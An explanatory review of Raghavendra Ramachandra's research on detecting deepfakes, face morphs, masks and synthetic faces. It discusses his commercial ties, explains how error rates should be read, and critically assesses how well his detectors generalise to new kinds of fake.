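# Raghavendra Ramachandra's research on deepfake and synthetic face detection

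## Who is Raghavendra Ramachandra, and which kinds of fake face does he study?

Raghavendra Ramachandra is a professor in the Department of Information Security and Communication Technology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Gjøvik. His field is biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from physical traits such as faces, fingerprints or finger veins. Much of his work concerns attacks that make these systems accept the wrong person, and how software can detect them. His NTNU staff page, *Raghavendra Ramachandra*, lists "Fake Face Generation and Detection" among his competences, along with the detection of face morphs (single images blended from two people) and presentation attacks (copies of someone's trait shown to a sensor).

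A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with deep learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not, or to appear somewhere they were not. Researchers use the word loosely. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) tabulates definitions from more than 370 publications. One covers only cloned voices used for fraud, another satirical videos with realistic faces, and a third synthetic teaching videos for people with autism. Ramachandra's subject only partly overlaps with deepfakes, since it includes fake faces made without deep learning, such as rubber masks.

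In his undated *Curriculum vitae with track record*, Ramachandra lists a 2010 doctorate from the University of Mysore and Telecom SudParis, a research post at NTNU from 2012 and his professorship from 2017. He also lists 65 journal articles, 254 conference papers and four patents. NTNU's publication list shows work on other subjects, including a method for detecting artificially ripened bananas, but his research on fake faces has drawn steady outside funding. He led work packages in two EU projects on manipulated images, SOTAMD (2019–2021) and iMARS (2020–2025), and in a biometrics project for the American intelligence research agency IARPA. He is also an editor for the international standards committee on biometrics. Most of his papers have several authors, and the first is often a colleague or a doctoral student.

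### Mobai and SAFE

Ramachandra has a commercial interest in this subject. He founded the face recognition company Mobai in 2019 with Brage Strand, Martin Stokkenes and two fellow NTNU professors, Kiran Raja and Christoph Busch, according to Biometric Update's *Mobai secures $2.8M in seed funding for more secure face biometrics*. Raja and Busch often co-author his papers. Mobai sells face verification to banks and other heavily regulated businesses, and its platform includes deepfake detection. His CV does not list the company, and Biometric Update does not report whether he still owns part of it.

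The company and the university also share projects, including SALT, which develops privacy-preserving face verification and attack detection. Biometric Update's *€2.8M funding for startup Mobai's biometric data protection project* lists Mobai's partners in SALT as NTNU, the Belgian university KU Leuven, the bank SpareBank 1 Østlandet and the payment and identity firm Vipps BankID. Ramachandra was NTNU's contact for the project.

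The newest link is the Secure Anti-Fraud Excellence Centre (SAFE), a research centre on digital fraud that NTNU announced in February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Mobai joins Norway's new digital fraud research center*, it has 50 million Norwegian kroner (about US$5.2 million) for five years, and Mobai is its main biometric technology partner. Norway's financial regulator recorded fraud losses of 1.2 billion kroner in 2024, twice the figure for 2022. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, opened the centre on 10 August 2026. NTNU's *News and Events* lists the savings bank foundation Sparebankstiftelsen Hedmark, SpareBank 1 Østlandet and Mobai as supporters. An NTNU job advert, *Researcher in Biometric Security and Anti-Fraud Technologies*, lists only the bank and the foundation as funders, so Mobai may be contributing technology rather than money.

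Accounts of his role at the centre differ. Biometric Update described him as its leader, and he calls himself its "PI (principal investigator) and Director". The centre's own site, NTNU's *Secure Anti-Fraud Excellence (SAFE) Centre*, gives more detail. It says Peggy Lill Sandbekken coordinates the centre and its dealings with partners, while Ramachandra leads technical coordination of the research and the biometric testing.

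The commercial interest matters most in the testing. SAFE offers independent evaluations to technology providers, banks and public bodies, so a co-founder of Mobai oversees tests that Mobai or its competitors might commission. NTNU's *Biometric Test Center* states that SAFE has no formal accreditation yet, is still building its impartiality safeguards, and for now delivers "research-based evaluations and pre-compliance testing". These are reasons to give more weight to results on data sets that other groups can obtain to rerun the tests, though they don't make any published error rate wrong.

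### How a system compares two faces, and where a fake gets in

A face recognition system does not compare photographs pixel by pixel. It first finds the face in each image, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the crop into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, which engineers call an embedding. They train the network on many photographs of each of many people, until two pictures of one person give lists that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of two people do not. The system then measures the angle between the two lists. A common score is the cosine of that angle:

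similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The score is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen, the system declares a match. One image is usually a stored reference, such as a passport photograph, and the other is a new image from a camera.

That calculation does not test whether the fresh capture came from a living person. A good enough copy of the right face produces a matching embedding, so operators add a separate detector for fakes.

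A fake can reach the system by two routes. In a presentation attack, the impostor puts something in front of the camera, such as a printed photo, a screen playing a video or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital file into the software behind it, for instance through a program that imitates a webcam. The same deepfake video can be used in either attack. If it is played on a tablet and filmed again, it picks up glare, screen patterns and the flatness of the display, which a detector can use. An injected file has none of those marks, so the detector must rely on whatever traces the generator left in the pixels. NTNU's *Biometrics*, which sets out SAFE's research themes, lists deepfakes under injection attacks.

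An attacker can also target the stored reference image. A doctored passport photograph corrupts every later comparison, even when the camera at the border captures a genuine image of the traveller.

### Swaps, synthetic faces, morphs and masks

In 2018 Ali Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and Busch published *A Taxonomy of Audiovisual Fake Multimedia Content Creation Technology*. The title suggests a useful way to classify fakes, by the technology that makes them. That same year, the three were among the researchers who tested detectors on a kind of fake absent from the training data. For face recognition, it is important to distinguish four kinds of fake.

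A face swap uses software to replace a person's face in real footage with someone else's, leaving the hair, body, room and often the voice unchanged. One real person therefore supplies the performance and another supplies the identity. Because most of each frame is authentic, a detector can use only the face region, its borders and any flicker between frames.

In a wholly synthetic face, a generative model produces the entire picture, and the person shown may never have existed. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) attributes the jump in realism to three families of model. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trains against a second network that learns to detect its output. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and new codes then produce new images. A diffusion model starts with random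 noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A fraudster can use an invented face to open an account under an invented name, though not to impersonate a real person. Synthetic faces also have legitimate uses, and SAFE plans to generate them for developing and testing biometric systems.

A face morph blends two people's photographs into one image that a recognition system may match to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embeddings of two strangers are 80 degrees apart. Their similarity is then 0.17, well below a threshold of 0.4, so the system treats them as different people. If the morph's embedding falls halfway between theirs, it is 40 degrees from each, for a similarity of 0.77, and both people pass. Real morphs seldom fall exactly halfway, but they don't have to in order to match both people. In the typical fraud, one person submits the morph with a passport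 application and gets a genuine passport, which a second person then uses to travel. Editing software can make a morph without deep learning, but GANs and diffusion models can also make them.

Masks are physical objects, ranging from a face printed on paper to a silicone copy of a particular person's head, so they can reach the system only through the camera. A detector checks for material that does not behave like skin, or for missing signs of life.

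Ramachandra's recent remarks in the Norwegian press are mostly about masks and other presentation attacks. On 3 October 2026, the science news site Forskning.no published *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* ("Face masks can threaten your digital security"), an article that NTNU had produced and paid for. In it, he said that banks and passport controls have good reasons to use biometrics, but that the systems have proved vulnerable to presentation attacks. For example, someone who wanted to get into his phone could download his Facebook profile picture and print it on paper. He also warned that lifelike masks can fool systems from mobile phones to door access.

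In *Svindlere kopierer ansiktet ditt* ("Scammers copy your face"), published in the online newspaper ABC Nyheter on 22 September, Johnsen (2026) quoted Ramachandra calling the contest between attackers and detectors "a cat-and-mouse game". The picture caption is about criminals who once wore masks to hide their own identity and now use them to steal someone else's, so the remark probably also refers to masks.

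He has held this view for years. *Blood vessels prove you're you*, an older Norwegian SciTech News article, describes a sensor that reads fingerprints and finger veins together. In it, he said of fooling identity checks with masks and false passports that "it's easy and it happens". He proposed checking several traits at once, including veins, which are very hard to fake.

He doesn't give a view on deepfakes or AI policy in any of these remarks. He is a named co-author of two European Association for Biometrics papers on biometrics policy: a 2021 reply to the European Data Protection Supervisor about misunderstandings in biometrics, and a 2023 position paper, with nearly fifty authors, on free travel in the Schengen area.

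### How to read an error rate

A fake detector scores how suspicious each sample looks and flags everything above a threshold. The missed-fake rate is the share of fakes it accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine samples it flags as fake. Papers on presentation attacks call these rates APCER and BPCER, and papers on morphs call them MACER and BSCER. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but lets more fakes through. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flags everything misses no fakes.

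Researchers commonly combine the missed-fake rate and the false-alarm rate into a single figure in one of two ways. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the two rates are the same. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both figures are useful for comparing detectors, but a bank has to fix its threshold in advance, and neither figure shows whether that threshold will keep working. If a new camera or a new kind of fake shifts all the scores, a detector can keep a high AUC while its old threshold stops working.

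Averages over several kinds of attack can also mislead. A detector that catches every printed photo but misses half of all silicone masks has an average missed-fake rate of 25% if there are equal numbers of each, which doesn't reflect its performance on either kind.

The share of flagged samples that are really fake also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a detector misses 5% of fakes and falsely flags 2% of genuine samples. A bank runs it on 100,000 submissions, of which 100 are fake.

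| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 fakes and raises 2,093 alarms in doing so. Only 95 of those alarms are right, or about 4.5%. For every fraudster it stops, it also holds up 21 honest customers. In general, if p is the share of fakes among submissions, m the missed-fake rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

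share of alarms that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of fake and genuine samples (p = 0.5), 97.9% of the same detector's alarms are correct. If one in a thousand submissions to the bank is fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for even half of the bank's alarms to be correct.

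## Can his image detectors recognise fakes made by a method they were not trained on?

Ramachandra's image detectors often miss fakes made by a new method, unless it closely resembles one in the training data. He and his colleagues first tested this in 2018, on face swaps, computer graphics and other tampering. Since then, most of his evidence has come from morphs in passport-style photographs.

### The 2018 test

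For *Fake Face Detection Methods*, Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and colleagues (2018) collected more than 53,000 images from 150 videos. The fakes were made with computer graphics or by tampering with real footage in many different ways. The team added more than 3,200 images from a smartphone face-swap app.

They compared two kinds of detector. The older kind measures texture by a fixed rule. Local binary patterns, for instance, record which of each pixel's neighbours are brighter than it, and a classifier then uses the counts of each pattern. The newer kind, deep networks, learns its own features from labelled examples.

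*Exploiting Human Social Cognition for the Detection of Fake and Fraudulent Faces* (2019), by another team, followed the 2018 protocol on these images, and its tables show the size of the gap between detecting fakes from familiar and unfamiliar methods. The first test used 1,500 genuine faces and 1,500 fakes made by methods included in the detector's training. The second used 1,500 fakes made by methods not included in it. All values are percentages.

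| Detector | Missed fakes, known methods | Missed fakes, new methods | False alarms, both tests | Equal error rate, known | Equal error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local binary patterns | 3.8 | 89.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 48.7 |
| AlexNet | 7.8 | 91.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 32.1 |
| VGG19 | 2.5 | 90.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.4 |
| ResNet50 | 2.3 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 30.3 |
| Xception | 2.5 | 93.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 26.9 |
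| Inception | 0.7 | 91.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 |

The table has only one column for false alarms because each detector's false-alarm rate was the same in both tests. Genuine faces still passed at the old threshold, but so did about nine in ten of the new fakes. An operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed that the detectors were missing these fakes.

A different threshold would have caught more of the fakes. For Xception, the equal-error threshold would have cut missed fakes from 93% to 27%, but raised false alarms from 0.1% to 27%. Finding that threshold requires examples of the new fakes.

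The six detectors did even worse on a third set, which had 1,576 fakes from two face-swap apps. Their equal error rates were 41% to 46%, where guessing gives 50%. The 2019 team's own detector, which compares each face with a memory of 200 earlier ones, did better, but it missed half of the fakes from new methods in the second test.

AlexNet dates from 2012, and all six detectors predate the diffusion models that make many of today's fakes, so the table is no guide to a current detector's error rate. The explanation for the failure is much less out of date.

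### Why a detector misses new fakes

A classifier trained to separate genuine images from fakes can use any consistent difference between the two sets, and the easiest one to find is often a side effect of the software that made the fakes. Many GANs, for example, build a large image by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which can leave a regular pattern that shows up when an analyst breaks the image down into coarse and fine detail. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Image Detection with Vision Transformers* (Srinanda, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector that worked well on GAN images but less well on images from diffusion models.

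A classifier that relies on such a pattern in effect accepts any face without it. A fake from a new generator may have other flaws, but it lacks the old generator's pattern, so the classifier labels it genuine. This fits the 2018 results, in which false alarms held steady while missed fakes rose sharply.

Fine traces are also easy to destroy. In another test in *Exploiting Human Social Cognition for the Detection of Fake and Fraudulent Faces*, Xception classified 99.4% of uncompressed images correctly but only 85.5% after strong compression, even though the test used the same kinds of manipulation as its training data.

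A detector can instead look for ways an image differs from genuine faces. Khodabakhsh (2021) took this approach in a doctoral thesis that Ramachandra co-supervised, after finding that general-purpose detectors performed poorly on fakes made by new methods. Khodabakhsh wrote the paper on that detector with Busch, without Ramachandra. The risk is that an unfamiliar camera can also make a genuine face look unusual.

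New fakes may also differ in which parts of the face they change. Most morphs blend two whole faces, but in *Deep Composite Face Image Attacks*, Singh and Ramachandra (2022) used a GAN to assemble faces from features of two people. They made 526,000 composites from 1,000 synthetic identities, using 526 combinations of features. They ran three existing morph detectors on 14 of the combinations, and 43 people also tried to spot the fakes. The genuine images in this collection also show synthetic people, so a detector can't succeed just by picking out faces generated by software. However, this means the test can't measure how often these detectors would flag a real traveller's photograph.

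### Frozen networks for finding morphs

Ramachandra's more recent detectors start from a large network already trained on general pictures. Further training leaves this network unchanged and adjusts only a small part added to it, which in principle has less capacity to memorise one generator's quirks. These detectors judge a single photograph, such as one submitted with a passport application, without a trusted picture of the applicant to compare it with.

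Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer*, used a network that divides a face image into 144 patches, combines information from all of them at every stage, and summarises the image in 1,024 numbers. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. The team trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

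The team tested the detector on morphs from five methods, along with 1,270 genuine photographs of 140 people. Two of the methods line up landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and then blend the pixels. The other three use GANs, and two of those are versions of MIPGAN, a morph generator that Ramachandra helped to develop. None of the five uses a diffusion model. The team trained the detector on one method at a time and tested it on all five, so in 20 of the 25 pairings the test morphs came from a method it had not been trained on.

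On digital images, the average equal error rate was 2.5% when training and test morphs came from the same method and 16.4% when they came from different methods. The error across methods varied widely. As expected for two similar methods, training on one version of MIPGAN and testing on the other gave errors of only 0.9% and 2.6%, depending on which was used for training. Detectors trained on the first landmark method also did fairly well on the GAN morphs, with errors of 3% to 11%. Morphs from the second landmark method, whose post-processing hides many of the flaws, were much harder to detect. A detector trained on StyleGAN morphs had an equal error rate of 37.9% on them. To catch 95% of them, it would have had to flag 87% of the genuine photographs.

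Zhang and colleagues report that their detector generalised better on digital images than seven earlier ones, but it beat the runner-up by only 1.4 percentage points. In the detailed results for training on the second landmark method, the two detectors have the same 15 figures for digital images, to two decimal places. Two different systems are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so this is probably a copying error. The published averages include those figures, which makes even the small lead doubtful.

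Diffusion morphs seem to fit the general pattern. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) cites work by Colbois and colleagues, who tuned detectors to landmark, GAN or diffusion morphs and found that the detectors did poorly on types they weren't tuned to.

*R-FLoRA* (2026), which Ramachandra wrote alone, uses the image half of CLIP as its frozen network. CLIP is a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then reused) that learned to match pictures with captions. It is good at recognising what a picture shows, but the marks of morphing are small and local. To help detect them, Ramachandra adds a Laplacian filter, which responds strongly where brightness changes abruptly, as it can along a blended edge.

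For each patch of the face, the system computes the average, variance and energy of the filter's response. It averages these over the whole image and turns them into a single number g between 0 and 1, which controls how far the trained addition may alter CLIP's processing:

adapted output = TW + α g TAB

T holds CLIP's description of the patches, and W is one of CLIP's frozen matrices. A and B are small matrices that training adjusts, and α is a fixed scale. The value of g controls how much the trained part changes CLIP's behaviour, from almost no change near 0 to the full effect near 1. The system applies this adjustment in the last three layers, to the calculations that determine which patches influence one another and what they pass on.

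The system uses the filter's patch-by-patch measurements again just before the final decision, so that a suspicious spot can count even if the rest of the face looks clean. One term in the training objective also keeps genuine images close to CLIP's original description of them and pushes morphs away from it. Training adjusts about 9.3 million of the system's parameters, while CLIP has roughly 427 million. A check takes about 13 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

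The test material is broader than in the earlier study. Its four collections contain 3,879 genuine photographs and 30,562 morphs made with two landmark methods, two GANs and three diffusion models. Ramachandra reports that R-FLoRA beat nine recent detectors in accuracy and in how well it carried over from one collection to another. He also says the filter is especially helpful with unseen morphing methods.

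All four collections contain morphs from all seven methods, so a detector trained on any complete collection has already been trained on every method in the other three. Testing it on another collection changes only the people and the cameras. At least three of the seven methods (the two MIPGAN versions and a diffusion method called PIPE) came from Ramachandra's group, according to NTNU's publication list. One collection has only 102 genuine photographs, so even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be close to 3%.

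### Printing and scanning

In some countries applicants hand in a paper photograph, which an official scans. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with one photo printer and one office scanner. They also compressed the scans to 15 kilobytes or less to imitate the image stored in a passport chip. For comparison, they ran a 2022 detector by Ramachandra and Guoqiang Li that measures texture separately in several regions of the face. The table gives average equal error rates in percent.

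| Images | Vision transformer, same morph method | Vision transformer, new method | 2022 texture detector, same method | 2022 texture detector, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 2.5 | 16.4 | 0.3 | 22.6 |
| Printed and scanned | 4.2 | 21.9 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Printed, scanned and compressed | 3.9 | 22.9 | 0.7 | 16.6 |

The vision transformer did worse when the images had been printed and scanned. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the frozen network had learned only from digital pictures and the scans contained less detail. The older texture detector, however, got much better at recognising new kinds of morph.

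That improvement is suspicious because printing and scanning remove information, which should not make an unfamiliar morph easier to detect. But another of the older detectors, trained on StyleGAN morphs, had an equal error rate of 50% on digital MIPGAN morphs, which is no better than guessing, and 0% on the printed ones. Perhaps the genuine and morphed prints differed in some way unrelated to morphing, such as how or when they were scanned, or the tables may contain a mistake. Researchers should repeat the tests on printed photographs with other printers and scanners before anyone relies on the low error rates.

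Ramachandra tested R-FLoRA only on digital images, so it does not settle the matter. He gives the cost of printing and scanning at that scale as one reason, and adds that many countries now accept only digital photographs. The omission matters little for those countries, but it matters a good deal elsewhere because R-FLoRA depends on fine detail that a printer can blur. Its training included blurred and compressed images, which may help.

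### Asking a chatbot

Zero-shot detection requires no training on fakes. The user shows a general model a face and asks whether it is a morph. In an early test that Ramachandra describes, CLIP scored pictures against written descriptions, and short, precise descriptions worked best. In *ChatGPT Encounters Morphing Attack Detection* (2025; journal version 2026), Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues extended the idea to chat models that accept images and to general vision models. They wanted to address existing detectors' poor performance on unfamiliar data and lack of any explanation for their verdicts.

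Such a test involves no training, so there is no training set from which to hold out a generator. A chat model can't overfit to morphs it wasn't trained on. But companies don't publish the full training data for their commercial models, so researchers can't rule out that it included morphs, or articles explaining how to spot them.

A related study from Ramachandra's group and Mobai, *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), gave the models an easier task by letting them compare two images. The study used photographs of 54 real people in a passport-enrolment setting. ChatGPT-4o was more accurate than Gemini, especially on GAN morphs, but it refused or failed to answer more often and its explanations were less consistent. Both models performed poorly in difficult conditions. Companies have since replaced both models several times,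 so the ranking has little practical value now.

### Wholly synthetic portraits

Ramachandra does not appear to have published a detector designed for fully synthetic portraits. None of the titles on NTNU's list from 2021 to November 2026 describes one, though a paper could include a side experiment that its title doesn't mention. The list includes SynMorph, a collection of morphs made from synthetic faces. His evidence on GANs and diffusion models therefore comes mainly from morphs.

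A detector trained on morphs may not recognise invented faces, because a morph contains traces of two people and of the attempt to merge them, while an invented face has no second person in it. To make their detector learn the signs of morphing and not those of the GAN, Zhang and colleagues ran genuine photographs through the GAN and added the results to the training data, labelled as genuine. That is sensible for checking passport photographs, but it also teaches the detector to accept GAN-made pictures of a single person, such as synthetic portraits. Ramachandra's morphs are also frontal portraits that meet passport rules, while a fake profile picture can have any pose, lighting or background.

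Srinanda and colleagues tested a general image detector independently of Ramachandra. It combined three vision transformers, which they retrained on fakes, whereas Ramachandra kept his networks frozen. Their data came from eight public deepfake collections, mostly of face swaps. On about 396,000 test images, the detector had an AUC of 0.968 and an equal error rate of 9%. ResNet50, one of the networks in the 2018 comparison, had an equal error rate of 36% on the same images.

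That supports Ramachandra's move to large pretrained networks, but the threshold problem from 2018 remains. The combined detector classified 84.4% of the images correctly, whereas a threshold at the equal-error point would have given 91%. Calling every image fake would have scored about 81%, the share of test images that were fake. Srinanda and colleagues also give no separate results for generators missing from the training data. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) reports a harsher test on more than 500,000 new, high-quality deepfakes. Fewer than half of the detectors reached an AUC above 0.6, and simple changes such as JPEG compression could significantly lower their performance.

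For wholly synthetic faces, the closest comparison is *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026). The study tested how well six chat models could find the fakes among 350 portraits generated by seven leading image models and 50 real photographs. Given a real and a fake face side by side, GPT-5.2 picked out the fake 82.5% of the time on average, and up to 97.9% for particular generators. Results varied widely between generations of chat model. The paired test is easier than a bank's task because exactly one face in each pair is always fake, so the model only has to choose between them. A bank checks one face at a time, and nearly all of them are genuine.

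## How do his video detectors work, and do they hold up on other recordings?

Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and Busch (2019), in *Subjective Evaluation of Media Consumer Vulnerability to Fake Audiovisual Content*, tested how well people spot fake videos without software. They showed 30 participants 48 real and fake videos from a public video-sharing site. The fakes were made with six methods, from prosthetic make-up to deepfakes, and participants failed to detect two of the six kinds. Participants did better if they knew the person shown or had a reference video introducing the person and their behaviour. In his thesis, Khodabakhsh then built detectors for the kinds of fake that fooled viewers most.

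Thirty people is a small sample, but a larger and much newer study supports the same conclusion. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge 40 clips from each of two research collections. Half the clips were fake, so guessing would give 50%. Participants got 63% right on FakeAVCeleb and 60% on the other collection. They saw the correct answer after each clip and then judged the same clips again, but still got only 68% right. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In earlier research, automatic detectors had scored 87.5% to 97.5% on the same FakeAVCeleb clips.

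In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could spot fake still portraits from five generators. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but the newer generators didn't consistently fool more people.

### Voting frame by frame

A fake video can contain flaws within a frame or odd changes between frames, such as flicker or unnatural blinking. Engineers often detect the changes with a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, or with 3D convolutions, which are filters that span several frames. Singh and Ramachandra's *DLDFD* (2022) leaves out both to save computation and treats a video as a set of still pictures.

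Their software finds the face in each frame and scales it to 224 by 224 pixels. Three small filter layers process it, a fourth merges their outputs, and ResNet-50 then labels the face real or fake. The video gets the label that most of its frames got. This vote improves accuracy less than it would if mistakes on different frames were independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a detector that mislabels one will often mislabel the next. If the mistakes were independent, a detector that was right on 60% of frames would reach the right majority vote over 101 frames about 98% of the time.

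Singh and Ramachandra trained the system on about 1.68 million frames from FaceForensics++, a public collection with 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes made with each of four methods. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the person's identity, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change only the expression.

When the training data included all four methods, DLDFD was 96.07% accurate, compared with 85.14% for the best earlier 3D network. The two figures may not be strictly comparable. The test set had 700 videos, and classifying 596 of them correctly gives 85.14%, but no whole number of correct videos gives 96.07%.

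They then left one method at a time out of training and tested on it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with three earlier 3D networks for comparison.

| Method left out | DLDFD | 3D ResNet | 3D ResNeXt | I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | 94.3 | 59.6 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| DeepFakes | 69.3 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| NeuralTextures | 49.2 | 64.3 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Face2Face | 40.0 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
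| Average | 63.2 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

The abstract highlights the FaceSwap result, but on average DLDFD was the least accurate of the four networks. Singh and Ramachandra suggest that it can detect fakes made with new methods if those methods change the person's identity. That explains the FaceSwap result, but DeepFakes also changes the person's identity, and DLDFD did worse on it than the other three networks. The FaceSwap result is also odd because DLDFD scored the same 94.28% whether or not its training data included FaceSwap.

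Singh and Ramachandra trained and tested DLDFD only on the heavily compressed version of the collection. Their results therefore apply to poor-quality video and don't show how DLDFD performs when the amount of compression changes. They also didn't test it on a second collection.

### Letting a search design the detector

DLDFD does not analyse sound, so it cannot detect a cloned voice over genuine footage. Ramachandra's two audio-visual detectors from 2024 analyse the face and voice together. Aravinda Reddy PN of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur is first author on both papers.

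In *Straight Through Gumbel Softmax Estimator based Bimodal Neural Architecture Search*, PN, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024) started with two pretrained ResNet-34 networks. One, trained on ImageNet photographs, processes the face. The other, trained on VoxCeleb speech recordings, processes a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Early layers in these networks detect simple details, and later layers detect larger patterns. Traces of a fake could appear at any layer, so the team used outputs from intermediate layers.

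They let an algorithm decide which outputs to use and how to combine them, an approach called neural architecture search. It makes choices at two levels:

- **Which features to use.** The algorithm keeps or drops each possible connection from the face and speech networks to a set of fusion units, called cells.
- **How to combine them.** Inside a cell, it picks from five operations. It can discard the inputs, add them, use attention (which weights parts of one input by their relevance to the other), let one input control how much of the other passes through, or join them end to end and feed them to a trained layer.

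The algorithm alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights on training videos and adjusting the probability of each choice on separate validation videos. Once the choices have settled, the team trains the resulting design for 100 passes through the data.

Networks normally learn by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would affect the error. An all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, because a slight change in a probability usually leaves the choice as it was. The Gumbel-Softmax method gets around this by giving every option a weight:

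S_i = exp((log θ_i + G_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp((log θ_j + G_j)/λ)

Here θ_i is the current probability of option i, G_i is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, and λ is the temperature. With this noise, picking the option with the highest log θ_i + G_i selects each option i with probability exactly θ_i.

Suppose three operations have probabilities θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the noise is G = (0.2, 1.0, −0.1). The noise lifts the second operation above the first.

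| Temperature λ | Operation 1 | Operation 2 | Operation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In the "straight-through" version, the network runs with the winning option alone, but the algorithm calculates the gradient as if the network had used the weights. At a low temperature, the weights are close to a real choice, so the gradient is more accurate on average but varies more from one draw of noise to the next. PN and colleagues chose λ = 10, where the weights in this example are almost equal.

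### Does averaging remove the bias?

Many different draws of noise can lead to the same choice. If the noise in the example were (0.0, 0.9, 0.3), the second operation would still win, but at λ = 1 the weights would be 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18, which gives a different gradient. For their second detector, PN, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Rao Monte Carlo based Bi-Modal Neural Architecture Search*, keep the choice fixed, draw K sets of noise that all lead to it, and average the results:

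gradient = ∂f/∂D × (1/K) Σ_k ∂S(G^k)/∂(log θ)

D is the choice, f is the error the search is meant to reduce, and S(G^k) is the set of weights for the k-th draw of noise. They used K = 100 and λ = 0.1. The averaging makes training steadier because it reduces the influence of any one unusual draw.

PN and colleagues also state that the bias shrinks to zero as K grows. Bias here means the gap between the estimated gradient, averaged over all possible draws, and the true one. This claim is wrong. The method comes from Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, where averaging lowers the variance and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe it the same way. If X is the gradient from a single draw, then

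E[E[X | D]] = E[X]

variance with K draws = Var(E[X | D]) + E[Var(X | D)]/K

By the first equation, averaging over the noise behind each choice, and then over the choices, gives the same expected gradient as single draws. If single draws are biased, averaging a million of them leaves the same bias. In the second equation, raising K reduces only the last term, the variation between draws that lead to the same choice. PN and colleagues' own formulas don't support their claim either. As printed, the inequality that should compare the two methods' biases has the same method on both sides.

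The second search may still have had less bias than the first, because its temperature was a hundred times lower. Paulus and colleagues say an advantage of averaging is that it keeps the variance low enough to make low temperatures practical. Wang and Bui add that common software versions of the method leave out part of the derivative, so their expected gradient can differ from the one in the theory. The mistake is about how the search works and doesn't invalidate the detector's test scores.

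### FakeAVCeleb and SWAN-DF

PN and colleagues tested both detectors on two collections. By their count, FakeAVCeleb contains 500 real YouTube videos of 500 celebrities and 19,500 fakes, which alter the picture, the sound or both. SWAN-DF has 2,800 real videos and 24,000 fakes. Its real videos were shot on iPhones and iPads, so the collection is closer to a remote identity check than FakeAVCeleb is.

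On the two collections combined, the first detector (Gumbel-Softmax) had an AUC of 94.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The second (Gumbel-Rao) had 95.4% in its abstract and 95.5% in the results table. The first figure is uncertain because a separate table of settings gives an AUC of only 92% for the temperature and number of samples the team chose.

The Gumbel-Softmax detector was 95.5% accurate and the Gumbel-Rao detector was 96.5% accurate. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 93% of the videos in the two collections are fake. If the test set had the same mix, a detector that labeled every video fake would have been about 93% accurate.

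The search took 2 days on one graphics card for the Gumbel-Softmax detector and 1.5 days for the Gumbel-Rao detector, compared with 4 days for an older search method, BM-NAS. PN and colleagues report that the two detectors have 0.26 million and 0.20 million parameters, while the hand-designed systems they list have between 7 million and 174 million. But each detector needs two ResNet-34 networks, and a standard ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so the counts reported for the detectors must cover only the part that combines the features.

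The team balanced the data by adding altered copies of some videos, using 36 kinds of alteration. According to the first paper, they did this for the training and validation sets, and the training, validation and test data don't overlap. The 8,963 test videos are about 19% of the 46,800 originals, which fits a test set without altered copies. So a test video probably had no near-duplicate in the training data.

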